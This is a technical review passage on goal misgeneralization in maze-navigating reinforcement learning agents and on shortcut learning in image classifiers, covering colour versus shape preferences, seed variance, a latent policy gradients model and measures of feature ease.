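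The regression also has a weakness in the other direction, because the red line appears in both tests. An agent that avoids red for some unrelated reason would score high on both, whichever channel it uses to find its goal. A more direct check would be to put a red line alone in a black maze and see whether the agent can find it.

One agent, Agent-8894 (named after its random seed), clearly contradicts the simple version of the explanation. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would have chosen the gem over the red line, which it could not have detected. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent learned both shape and colour, and that it prefers green but gives more weight to the line's shape.

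Another 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background. The researchers expected no goal misgeneralization, because the goal appeared only in the red channel. Yet when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, a result the researchers say they cannot explain.

A different test of the same agents offers a possible explanation. When they had to choose between a red line and a blue or green one, some reached the red line first in more than 80% of levels. Even a complete preference for red would not produce a rate that high, so they must have been steering around the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest they may have perceived it as a wall. A yellow line has the same value in the green channel as a green line, so an agent that treats green as a sign of a wall might avoid the yellow line too and end up at the red gem. If so, its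 choice would have little to do with how easily it learned the colour or the shape of its goal.

### Rare agents

After noticing several outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line against a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so an agent can find the goal in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and average episode length for each pair.

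Some of the unusual agents fit the channel explanation well. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. The two lines differ only in the blue channel, which these agents seem to have ignored. Agent-1278 very strongly preferred blue lines and lost its skill when the maze contained only a red line and a green line, as expected of an agent that relied on blue.

The behaviour of other agents is harder to explain. Agent-410 also had a very strong preference for blue lines, but it performed well with red and green ones. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were red, green or blue, yet it readily pursued purple ones. Agent-9510 performed much worse when the maze contained two white lines, although each was identical to the goal it had trained on.

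Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. If the designer wanted an agent that goes to lines, this agent misgeneralized because of its random seed alone.

A single case is weak evidence of how common such agents are. The 95% confidence interval for one case in 512 runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the true rate is 1 in 500, an experiment with 100 seeds has an 82% chance of producing no such agent.

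The researchers also searched through 22 measurements for each agent, and a search that wide will turn up some oddities by chance. One agent on their list, Agent-6406, slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but they say the differences were so small that this was almost certainly a statistical artefact.

Testing the unusual agents on a second set of levels would show which oddities are stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a similar check on image classifiers, using certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image will not change the classifier's answer. For classifiers of handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For classifiers trained on a dataset of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low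 as 31.1%. A seed that produces the intended behaviour in one separating test may therefore do worse in another.

Variation between seeds also makes it harder to compare training methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this point about medical imaging, where models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on unfamiliar data. If two seeds of the same model can differ significantly, a significant difference between one model from each method is weak evidence that one method is better. In black mazes where seeds split evenly between two choices, two agents trained the same way will disagree half the time.

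### Whether colour is easier to learn than shape

Colour could plausibly be easier to learn than shape, because the agent receives colour values directly but has to learn to recognize a shape from the arrangement of many pixels. Image classifiers also often favour colour when colour and shape predict the answer equally well.

The argument predates the maze experiments. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in a simulated 3D room. In each episode, the agent received a one-word instruction and had to bump into whichever of two objects matched the word. Colour words applied to objects of any shape, and shape words to objects of any colour. A nonsense word such as "dax" always went with the same colour and shape, for example a black pencil. The researchers then gave the agent the word "dax" and a choice between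 a blue pencil and a black fork.

Hill and colleagues' agent tended to choose by colour after training on eight colour words and eight shape words. They suggest this may be because the agent has direct access to colour in its input, so specializing in colour earns reward faster. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape instead. They think the training data matter more here than the convolutional network. Brown and Young's maze agents, trained on objects whose colours occupied at most one channel, also tended to follow shape more than colour, though there was only one seed per agent.

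Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show another difficulty with calling colour easier to learn. The designer had two features in mind, colour and shape, but the network could use different ones, including a bright line in the red channel and a bright line in the green channel. On black backgrounds these two are about equally easy to learn, and which one an agent uses seems to depend on the seed. On textured backgrounds one is probably easier, and most agents use the same one. Agreement between seeds may therefore indicate that one feature is much easier to learn, but it does not identify that feature. Most of the first 100 agents chose the yellow gem, which misleadingly suggested that they preferred colour to shape.

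The study does not measure learnability separately from the agents' final choices. A researcher could do this by training some agents on a goal identifiable only by colour and others on a goal identifiable only by shape, then comparing how many steps each group needs to learn. The comparison would be informative only if it included each colour used in the experiment, on each background.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also warn that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference between colour and shape. The maze's pure colours are also unusual, since even a red bus in a photograph has some green and blue in it. An agent trained on photographs would rarely see an object that is entirely absent from one colour channel.

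## Predicting an agent's preferences from feature salience

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explained their agents' choices after observing them, while Brown and Young tried to predict such choices from a description of the training alone. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects, most of which matched the goal in only one feature or in none. They used the agents' choices to estimate how strongly each feature guides an agent, and built a model that predicts choices from those strengths. A designer could use such a model to check before training whether a pair of features is likely to give a one-sided result.

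### One goal, or two in sequence

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 for every other step, up to 200 steps. Goals are black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which makes 12 possible objects. When the agent trains on any one of them, colour and shape are perfectly correlated.

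Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps with PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps with one of the eight red or black objects as its second goal. They skipped blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel and should behave alike. The 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents make up the 108 agents in the main analysis. To fit the predictive model, they trained another 190 agents using distractors, which are objects that appear in the maze but give no reward, bringing the total to 298.

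The test objects also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond, none of which had been part of a goal. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time without reaching either. With 100 episodes per pair, chance alone can shift these percentages by about five points.

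### From choices to scores

To summarize 276 results per agent, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess. Each object gets one score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a 91% probability. "Neither object" is also scored as an outcome, with its score fixed at zero. If an object's score is negative, the agent usually runs out of time before reaching it, not counting episodes in which it reached the other object.

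Scores like these can only describe an agent whose choices are consistent. If an agent prefers crosses to rings by four to one and rings to plus signs by four to one, the scores imply that it prefers crosses to plus signs by sixteen to one. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to plus signs and plus signs to crosses. Training doesn't rule out such an agent, because the agent never has to choose between two rewarding objects during training.

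To check for consistency, the researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. So a maze agent's choice in one separating test is usually consistent with its choices in others, though one test isn't enough to determine the whole ranking.

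### Which features guided the agents

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much an agent values that feature. For the one-stage agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most salient feature and black the least.

The exceptions matter when choosing a pair of features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Someone who tested colour against shape with only one of these goals would reach the opposite conclusion from someone who used the other.

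Black was probably weak because the maze walls are also black, so an agent that headed for black would run into walls. In the terms that Hermann and colleagues use for image classifiers, black is less predictive than red or blue, however available it is. Colour and shape agree in every episode, but only shape distinguishes a black goal from its surroundings. Black therefore lowers the average for colour without showing that colour is hard to learn.

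Training on one feature also changed how much agents valued others, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. Some of this confusion seems to come from visual similarity. In their fitted model, training on diamonds makes filled circles more attractive, and training on rings does the same for hollow diamonds. Each object fits in 16 × 16 pixels, and at that size these shapes are easy to mix up.

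### What earlier training changes

One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, though neither had earned it a reward for 3 million steps. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so nothing penalized the old preferences. Across the two-stage agents, preference scores for features that appeared only in the first goal were much higher than in agents whose training differed only in that feature.

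If the goals of the two training stages share a feature, the second stage strengthens the agent's preference for it. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The shared feature inhibited learning of the new one, probably because an agent already drawn to red earns reward from the start of the second stage and so has little to gain from learning about crosses. The learning curves fit this explanation. Reward usually falls when the goal changes and then recovers quickly, but in some runs it doesn't fall at all, because the agent already pursues a feature of the new goal.

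As a result, the order of the goals matters when they share a feature. Agents often valued the cross much less if it came in the second goal than if it came in the first. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

Inhibition, in which earlier training on one feature hinders learning of another, has been related to gradient starvation, in which an easily learned feature suppresses learning of others, and to blocking in animals. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, all the signals present share one prediction error, so once the light predicts the food, no error remains to drive learning about the tone. *PALMS* (2026) describes simulations with this model in which blocking appeared to weaken when the blocked signal was more salient.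 If maze agents work in the same way, earlier training on red should inhibit learning of a cross less than learning of a diamond.

Work on other networks also suggests that learning order has lasting effects but is only one influence. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that learning order was one reason networks' internal representations still favoured some features after the networks had learned all of them. According to *Representation biases* (2025), training a network on the harder of two features first narrowed the gap between them, but learning order did not fully explain the difference. Training an agent on the weaker feature first may therefore not make the two features equal.

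### The latent policy gradients model

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers called latents, one for each colour and shape. It simulates how training changes the latents, then uses them to predict the agent's choices.

The model represents an object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape. The list of latents is w, and S is the saliency matrix, a grid of numbers that determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature. The value of an object is

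v = φ · Sw

If S is diagonal, an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape latents, each multiplied by that feature's saliency. Off-diagonal entries allow for feature confusion.

The preference function turns values into choices. For a maze with objects A and B, it is

P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero.

During simulated training the maze contains only the goal, so the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (e^v + 1). The simulation changes the latents step by step to increase

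J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is entropy, which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, and τ sets its weight. Without entropy, the goal's value would keep growing forever. The direction in which J increases fastest is

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is the matrix S with its rows and columns swapped. Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so training always moves the latents along the same line. The movement stops when 1 − τv is zero, which means that the goal's value has reached 1/τ. The size of the total movement follows from the gap between the old value and 1/τ:

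w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

Geometrically, training projects the latents onto a flat surface, which consists of the lists of latents that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ. Sᵀφ is perpendicular to this surface, so training moves the latents to the nearest point on it. A second stage projects them onto another surface, starting from where the first stage ended. The formula assumes that each stage continues until the values settle.

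When the maze contains a distractor, the simulated update also lowers the value of the distractor's features. A red ring that gives no reward would therefore lower the value of red for an agent trained on a red cross.

### A worked example

Suppose every shape has a saliency of 2 and every colour a saliency of 1, with no cross-effects. The latents start at zero and 1/τ is 5. An agent trains on a red cross.

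The direction Sᵀφ has an entry of 2 for the cross and 1 for red, and its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. The goal's value must rise from 0 to 5, so Sᵀφ is multiplied by 5/5 = 1. The latents become 2 for the cross and 1 for red. Multiplying them by saliency again gives a value of 2 × 2 = 4 for the cross and 1 × 1 = 1 for red.

In the separating test, the agent chooses between a blue cross, worth 4, and a red diamond, worth 1. The three terms in the preference function are e⁴ ≈ 54.6, e¹ ≈ 2.7 and 1, so the predicted choice rates after rounding are 94% for the shape match, 5% for the colour match and 2% for neither.

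Saliency affects the value twice, once when the latent grows and once when the model computes the value, so a 2-to-1 ratio in saliency becomes a 4-to-1 ratio in value. The exponentials widen the gap further, so in this example a moderate difference between the features makes the agent's preference look absolute. With equal saliencies, the same agent would choose each object 48% of the time.

A second stage of training reproduces the effects that Brown and Young observed. After training on a red diamond, red is worth 1 and the diamond 4. A red cross is then already worth 1, so only 4 of the required 5 remain to be learned, and the update is four fifths as large as before. These are the resulting values:

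| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross ends up with less value than it would have without the earlier training. Reversing the order changes the result only when the goals share a feature.

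The example also agrees with the blocking simulations in *PALMS*. If colour had a saliency of 2 and shape a saliency of 1, the cross would have a value of 1 after training on the red cross alone, but only 0.2 if training on the red diamond came first. The weak new feature thus loses four fifths of its value, compared with one fifth for the strong new feature in the table.

### The fitted strengths

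In the real model, Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents, to bring the predicted choices as close as possible to the observed ones. These numbers are 55 entries of S, the value of τ and a common starting value for the latents.

The diagonal of SSᵀ gives the strength of each feature. In the worked example, this would be 4 for shapes and 1 for colours. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Three of the four training shapes are stronger than every colour, but the diamond is weaker than both red and blue.

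With these numbers, the projection formula predicts how agents trained on the two goals discussed earlier will behave. An agent trained on a red cross should choose a blue cross in about 56% of episodes and a red diamond in 12%, and reach neither in the rest. An agent trained on a red diamond should choose a red cross in 35% and a blue diamond in 29%. Changing only the shape of the training goal turns a clear preference for shape into a slight preference for colour.

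These forecasts are less extreme than the worked example because the fitted τ is 0.698, which makes 1/τ only about 1.4. The fitted latents also start slightly below zero, so the model predicts that untrained agents will ignore most objects.

Brown and Young interpret the strengths as learning rates, but they inferred them from agents' choices rather than from the time agents took to learn each feature. The model can predict preferences for new combinations of features it has already fitted, but a designer would have to train and test some agents before using it for a new colour or shape.

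### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler and more complicated versions. The table gives the average prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. For the middle column, they held out a quarter of the training sequences at a time. For the last column, they fitted the model to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage agents.

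| Model | All data | Hidden training sequences | One stage to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds interactions between features, without cross-effects | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No cross-effects | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

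No model that adds a value for colour to a value for shape could score below 0.125 on the full data, even with different values for each agent. The full model closed 89% of the gap between a model that assigns equal probabilities and that limit. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

Forgetting the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but the order of the stages matters much less. The version that ignores order covers 88% of the same distance, and on held-out training sequences its disadvantage is smaller than the standard error. Order strongly affects some agents, but only when their two goals share a feature. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 trained on two goals with nothing in common and eight trained on the same goal twice, which leaves only 40 where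 order should make much difference. Brown and Young also say their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

The last column is the strongest evidence for including order. The models there are fitted only to one-stage agents, so the fitting data contain no sequences, and the full model has a clearer advantage (0.185 against 0.202). For most pairs of goals, a designer could make a reasonable forecast from a list of the features the agent has trained on. Order is worth modelling if an earlier goal shares a feature with the new one.

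### Why shape won here and colour won earlier

Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and so did most of the first 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained. Brown and Young attribute their opposite result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, citing two earlier studies that found a preference for shape. Neither study shows that these networks prefer shape regardless of how they are trained.

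In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, match objects by shape or by colour. For example, a network shown a silver tuning fork could match it with a black tuning fork (same shape) or a silver guitar capo (same colour). On photographs from a psychology laboratory, 15 trained networks chose the shape match 63% of the time on average. Near the start of training they chose it 45% of the time, slightly favouring colour. Ritter and colleagues attribute the later shape preference partly to the labels in ImageNet, and Hill and colleagues also cite the training data as a cause.

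The other study suggests that colour is the easier feature to learn. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained small convolutional networks to name objects by shape, and the networks developed a shape preference after six examples of each of eight categories. Networks trained to name objects by colour developed a colour preference from even less data. Before training, the networks chose the colour match 42% of the time, the shape match 38% and the texture match 20%.

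Brown and Young's reward does not favour shape the way shape-based labels do, so something else must be the cause. Nobody has tested the following explanations, and several could be true at once.

Resolution could explain why Brown and Young's results differ from Langosco and colleagues', but probably not why they differ from Ramanauskas and Şimşek's. In the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the objects covered a few pixels at most, while each of Brown and Young's squares is 16 pixels wide, which is enough for a recognizable shape. But the squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze are not much smaller, at about 12 pixels wide.

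How the images are drawn may matter even when the objects are large. Feinman and Lake put texture in a separate fourth image channel because drawing it over the colours made even untrained networks favour shape. The shapes also differ between the maze studies. Brown and Young's objects include neither a line nor a gem, and their results show that changing the shape can reverse the preference.

Colour coding could have a similar effect. On a black floor, an agent that finds red crosses through the red channel cannot see a blue cross. A white floor has the maximum value in all three channels, so a red object does not stand out in the red channel but appears as a dark patch in the green and blue channels. A blue object appears as a dark patch in the red and green channels. An agent that relied on the green channel would see red, blue and black crosses as the same dark cross, so only shape could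 guide it. If the floor of Brown and Young's mazes is white, their existing data could test this idea. An agent trained on a red cross should pursue black and blue crosses and overlook green ones if it relied on the green channel, but overlook blue ones if it relied on the blue channel.

Every training sequence has only one seed, so chance is harder to rule out. Brown and Young argue that the large number of sequences partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for the broad finding that shape usually beat colour, but the 96 two-stage agents are copies of the 12 one-stage agents and inherit their quirks. In the one-stage results, the score for each shape is an average over three agents. If seeds split evenly between two preferences, as they did in one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's tests, all three agents would agree by chance a quarter of the time.

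For a direct comparison, researchers could train agents on the same red cross with a black or white floor, at 64 or 128 pixels, with grey walls that blend into neither floor. With 100 seeds for each of the four combinations, they could see whether the floor or the resolution changes the share of agents that follow shape, and how much that share varies by chance.

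## Image-classification experiments with equally predictive features

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "car" or "truck", to a picture. It takes no actions, so simpler actions or earlier reward cannot explain why it prefers one feature to another. The designer also decides exactly how well each feature predicts the label. Classifiers therefore show more directly than maze agents whether a network prefers the more easily learned of two equally predictive features.

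### Several cues, each sufficient alone

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, drew black-and-white images in three classes. Each image had two cues of 27 pixels each, and both cues depended on the class. One cue was a pattern of scattered pixels, spread evenly in the first class, gathered in the centre in the second and in the corners in the third. The other was a combination of three small symbols, each a plus sign or a cross.

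Networks trained on the symbols alone classified every new symbol image correctly, and networks trained on the pattern alone got 99% right. Networks trained on both cues together scored 96% on images with only the pattern. On images with only the symbols, they scored 33%, no better than guessing, even though the symbols were, if anything, the slightly more reliable cue.

Wolnitza and Dellen also measured how long each cue takes to learn alone, which the maze studies did not do. The networks needed about 95 passes through the training images to learn the pattern and about 849 to learn the symbols. When 23% of the images had a pattern from the wrong class, the networks began to use the symbols as well, and scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on patterns alone. The pattern had prevented the networks from using the symbols only while it was enough for a nearly perfect score.

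These networks were fully connected, with each pixel having its own weights, so they had to learn what a plus sign looks like at each position separately. A convolutional network might have learned the symbols much more easily.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared more cues and more kinds of deep neural network (DNN). They named their design after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out which rule to sort cards by. Suppose that in training each class has its own size, shape and colour, so that only objects in class 1 are small, only objects in class 2 are triangles and only objects in class 3 are blue. If the network is then shown a small blue triangle, which never appeared in training, choosing class 1 means it is going by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour.

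Scimeca and colleagues score a network on one cue by showing it every combination of cue values and measuring how often it gives the label that this cue indicates. If each cue has L possible values, a network that always follows one cue scores 100% on that cue and 1/L on each of the others.

Their first set of images showed simple objects on a black background, with three values each of colour, size, shape and orientation. They trained a fully connected network, a vision transformer (which cuts the picture into patches and learns how to combine them) and ResNet20, a convolutional network. All three relied almost entirely on colour. The first two scored at chance on the other three features, while ResNet20 also learned size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking hardly changed over ten random initializations, unlike the choice between red and green lines in the black mazes.

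When colour varied at random and so no longer predicted the label, size became the preferred cue, and the ranking of the remaining cues stayed the same. Similarly, if a designer removes the easiest proxy from a testbed, the agent may learn the next easiest proxy instead of the intended feature.

Scimeca and colleagues also used photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue accounted for their perfect accuracy on ordinary test images. The researchers suspect that the networks had also learned an unlabelled cue.

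### Measuring ease before the features compete

Scimeca and colleagues also measured how easy each cue is to learn without relying on the networks' preferences. They trained ResNet20 networks of different sizes on one cue at a time and looked for the smallest that could fit the training labels with less than 1% error. The smallest had 1,200 parameters for colour and 17,600 for shape. Even a network with 273,000 parameters was too small for orientation.

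Hermann and Lampinen tried measuring how well each feature can be decoded from an untrained network, which takes less compute. They made 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with each object at a random position and angle. A probe decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was the hardest. The order was the same in the larger ResNet-50.

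They then trained networks on images where two of the features always occurred together and both predicted the label. After training with colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly readable and shape much less so. After training with shape and texture, shape was more readable. In both cases, the more readable feature after training was the one that had been easier to read before training.

Training could suppress the feature that the network relied on less. When shape and colour both predicted every label, shape was harder to decode from some layers of the trained AlexNet than from the same layers before training. A designer who probes only the trained network might wrongly conclude that the architecture is bad at detecting shapes.

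| Measure | Ease of learning, easiest first | What networks favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data to learn one cue (Wolnitza and Dellen) | Pattern (95), symbols (849) | Pattern |
| Parameters needed to fit one cue (Scimeca and colleagues) | Colour (1,200), size (4,600), shape (17,600), orientation (over 273,000) | Colour, then size, shape, orientation |
| Probe on an untrained network (Hermann and Lampinen) | Colour, shape, texture | Colour over shape, shape over texture |

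All three measures rank the features correctly. The probe is the most convenient because it needs no training run, but the evidence for it is thin. Hermann and Lampinen tested only two pairs of image features, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Their image experiments also tested what a probe could decode from the trained networks, not which feature the networks followed when the two conflicted. Scimeca and colleagues partly fill that gap, since their networks did follow colour when it conflicted with shape.

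The probe also cannot show which feature is easier if it decodes both perfectly from the untrained network. No one has established how large a difference in decodability makes a one-sided result likely.

### Changing availability alone

Colour and shape differ in many ways, so a preference for colour does not show which difference causes it. Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could change a feature's availability without changing its predictivity.

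Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. One is the core feature, which corresponds to the intended feature of a testbed, and the other is the shortcut, which corresponds to the proxy. Each number z comes from a bell curve with a spread of 1, centred on μ if the label is +1 and on −μ if it is −1. Predictivity ρ is the probability that the sign of z matches the label:

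ρ = P(sign(z) = y), which requires μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for bell curves. For a predictivity of 0.9, μ is about 1.28.

The network never receives the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list x of 100 numbers that mixes them:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

The subscripts s and c stand for shortcut and core, each w is a random vector of length 1, and α is the feature's amplification. If α_s is 64 times α_c, the shortcut changes the input 64 times as much as the core feature does, but the amplification doesn't affect how often the shortcut's sign is right. Drawing an object larger or brighter has a similar effect.

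The second way to change availability is nesting. Hermann and colleagues pass a feature's part of the input through a number of fixed, random network layers before adding it to the rest. These layers preserve the information, but the classifier has to undo them to recover it. Nesting resembles the difference between colour, which a network can detect from a single pixel, and shape, which requires many, more closely than the first method does.

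To measure reliance, they test the trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers, including those where the features point to different labels. Let A_s be the share of answers that agree with the shortcut, and A_c the share that agree with the core feature. Their score is then equivalent to

reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

The score runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. If a network always gives the shared answer when the features agree, its score is 2q − 1, where q is the share of conflicts in which it follows the shortcut. An agent that followed the proxy in 80% of the tests that separate it from the intended goal would score 0.6 on this scale.

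Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier. When the features are equally predictive, the optimal reliance is zero, so a positive bias means that the network prefers the shortcut. But a network can have a positive bias without preferring the shortcut if the core feature is more predictive. Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, and their correlation within each class is 0.6, the value the researchers used. The optimal classifier then follows the core feature in about 84% of the cases where the two conflict, so its reliance is about −0.67. A network that followed each feature equally often would have a shortcut bias of 0.67.

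When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, eight-layer networks preferred the one with higher amplification. When amplification was equal, they preferred a feature with little nesting to a more deeply nested one.

With the data held fixed, deeper networks also had more shortcut bias. So did networks whose layers applied a nonlinear function, compared with networks whose layers only computed weighted sums. Practically all agents' networks are nonlinear in this way. The team's mathematical analysis, which approximates very wide networks with kernels, gives the same difference between nonlinear and linear networks.

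To test availability in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and used the colour of each shape as a feature. The square's area was fixed, and the circle's ranged from one to five times that size. Both colours predicted the label equally well, but ResNet18, a convolutional network, relied more on the circle's colour as the circle got larger.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how visible a texture was in photographs of ten kinds of object. They overlaid a different texture on each kind, then trained simple classifiers on raw pixels and on the outputs of six frozen pretrained networks. In the test photographs, the texture belonged to a different kind of object. The classifiers chose the label that matched the texture in 60% of cases when the overlay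 was at 15% strength, and in 90% when it was at 50%. The texture had predicted every training label at both strengths, so the change must come from how visible it was.

### When the easier feature is less reliable

Availability can also outweigh predictivity. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet18 still preferred the circle after Hermann and colleagues made it less predictive than the square. In the artificial data, amplifying the less predictive feature enough had the same effect.

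Hermann and Lampinen had found something similar in 2020 with lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard feature, which needs several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time.

The effect also appears in more natural pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet18 to tell land birds from water birds in images that combined photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, the network misclassified more birds on the wrong background, far more than an optimal classifier would. It did better on these birds when the researchers enlarged them, removed parts of the background or took out its colour. The background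 changes also affected a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, even though the researchers trained only its last layer on the bird images.

A few exceptions to an otherwise perfect correlation may not always make a network switch to the intended feature, although exceptions in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun. A designer will probably need more exceptions when the proxy is easier to learn and following it hurts performance less.

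### Features that a network represents but does not use

In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues built an extreme case by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that they tried a variety of networks, larger models, regularization, ensembles and training on deliberately perturbed images. Every network's answers depended entirely on the digit and stayed the same when the car was replaced with a truck.

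These networks ignored the photograph in their answers, but they still contained some information about it. Yunis trained small networks on the same images and probed their middle layers. In networks from the early rounds of the experiment, whose answers still followed the digit, a probe distinguished cars from trucks 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yunis warns that the 65% figure is probably too high because the probe was almost as large as the original network. An untrained network would be a useful comparison. Untrained networks also pass on a good deal of information about their input, so the probe may have detected traces of the photograph that training never removed.

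Yunis also found a way to make networks use the photograph. After each round of training, the method identifies the three strongest directions in every weight matrix and stops the next network from using them. In the first round, the strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. After many rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors in more than 70% of cases, so this kind of network can learn to use them. On larger image classifiers, the method did no better than training several networks from different random starts.

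The probe's accuracy was only slightly higher for the late networks (69%, with a spread of about four percentage points) than for the early ones (65%). A researcher with only these results could easily have missed that the networks had gone from not using the photograph at all to depending on it heavily.

A feature can also be essential to a network's task yet explain little of the variation in its hidden layers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes networks trained to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature copied one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

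Yet the small part that belonged to the hard feature still affected the network's answers. By shifting the layer's activity along the direction for the hard feature, the researchers could reverse the network's answer about that feature without affecting the other answer. This took a smaller shift than for the easy feature. But when they kept only the two directions with the most variation, as people often do to plot a network's activity in two dimensions, the network could still identify the easy feature and did no better than chance on the hard one. Anyone relying on that plot would think the network had learned only one feature.

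The same study qualifies the 2020 conclusion that the easiest feature dominates. The researchers trained convolutional networks to report an object's colour, shape and texture at once. Colour explained the most variation in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape did in ResNets, which have extra connections that let a layer's input bypass it. Both kinds of network still learned colour first and shape last. When the pictures contained three objects and the networks had to compare two of them, shape no longer explained the most variation in ResNets. How much variation a feature explains therefore depends on the architecture and the task as well as on how easy the feature is to learn.

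The share does affect later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the activity of these networks, using a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when neither was very predictive, but strongly preferred the easier one when both were highly predictive. This matters for an agent that receives its input from a pretrained vision network, because that network may already favour one of the designer's two features.

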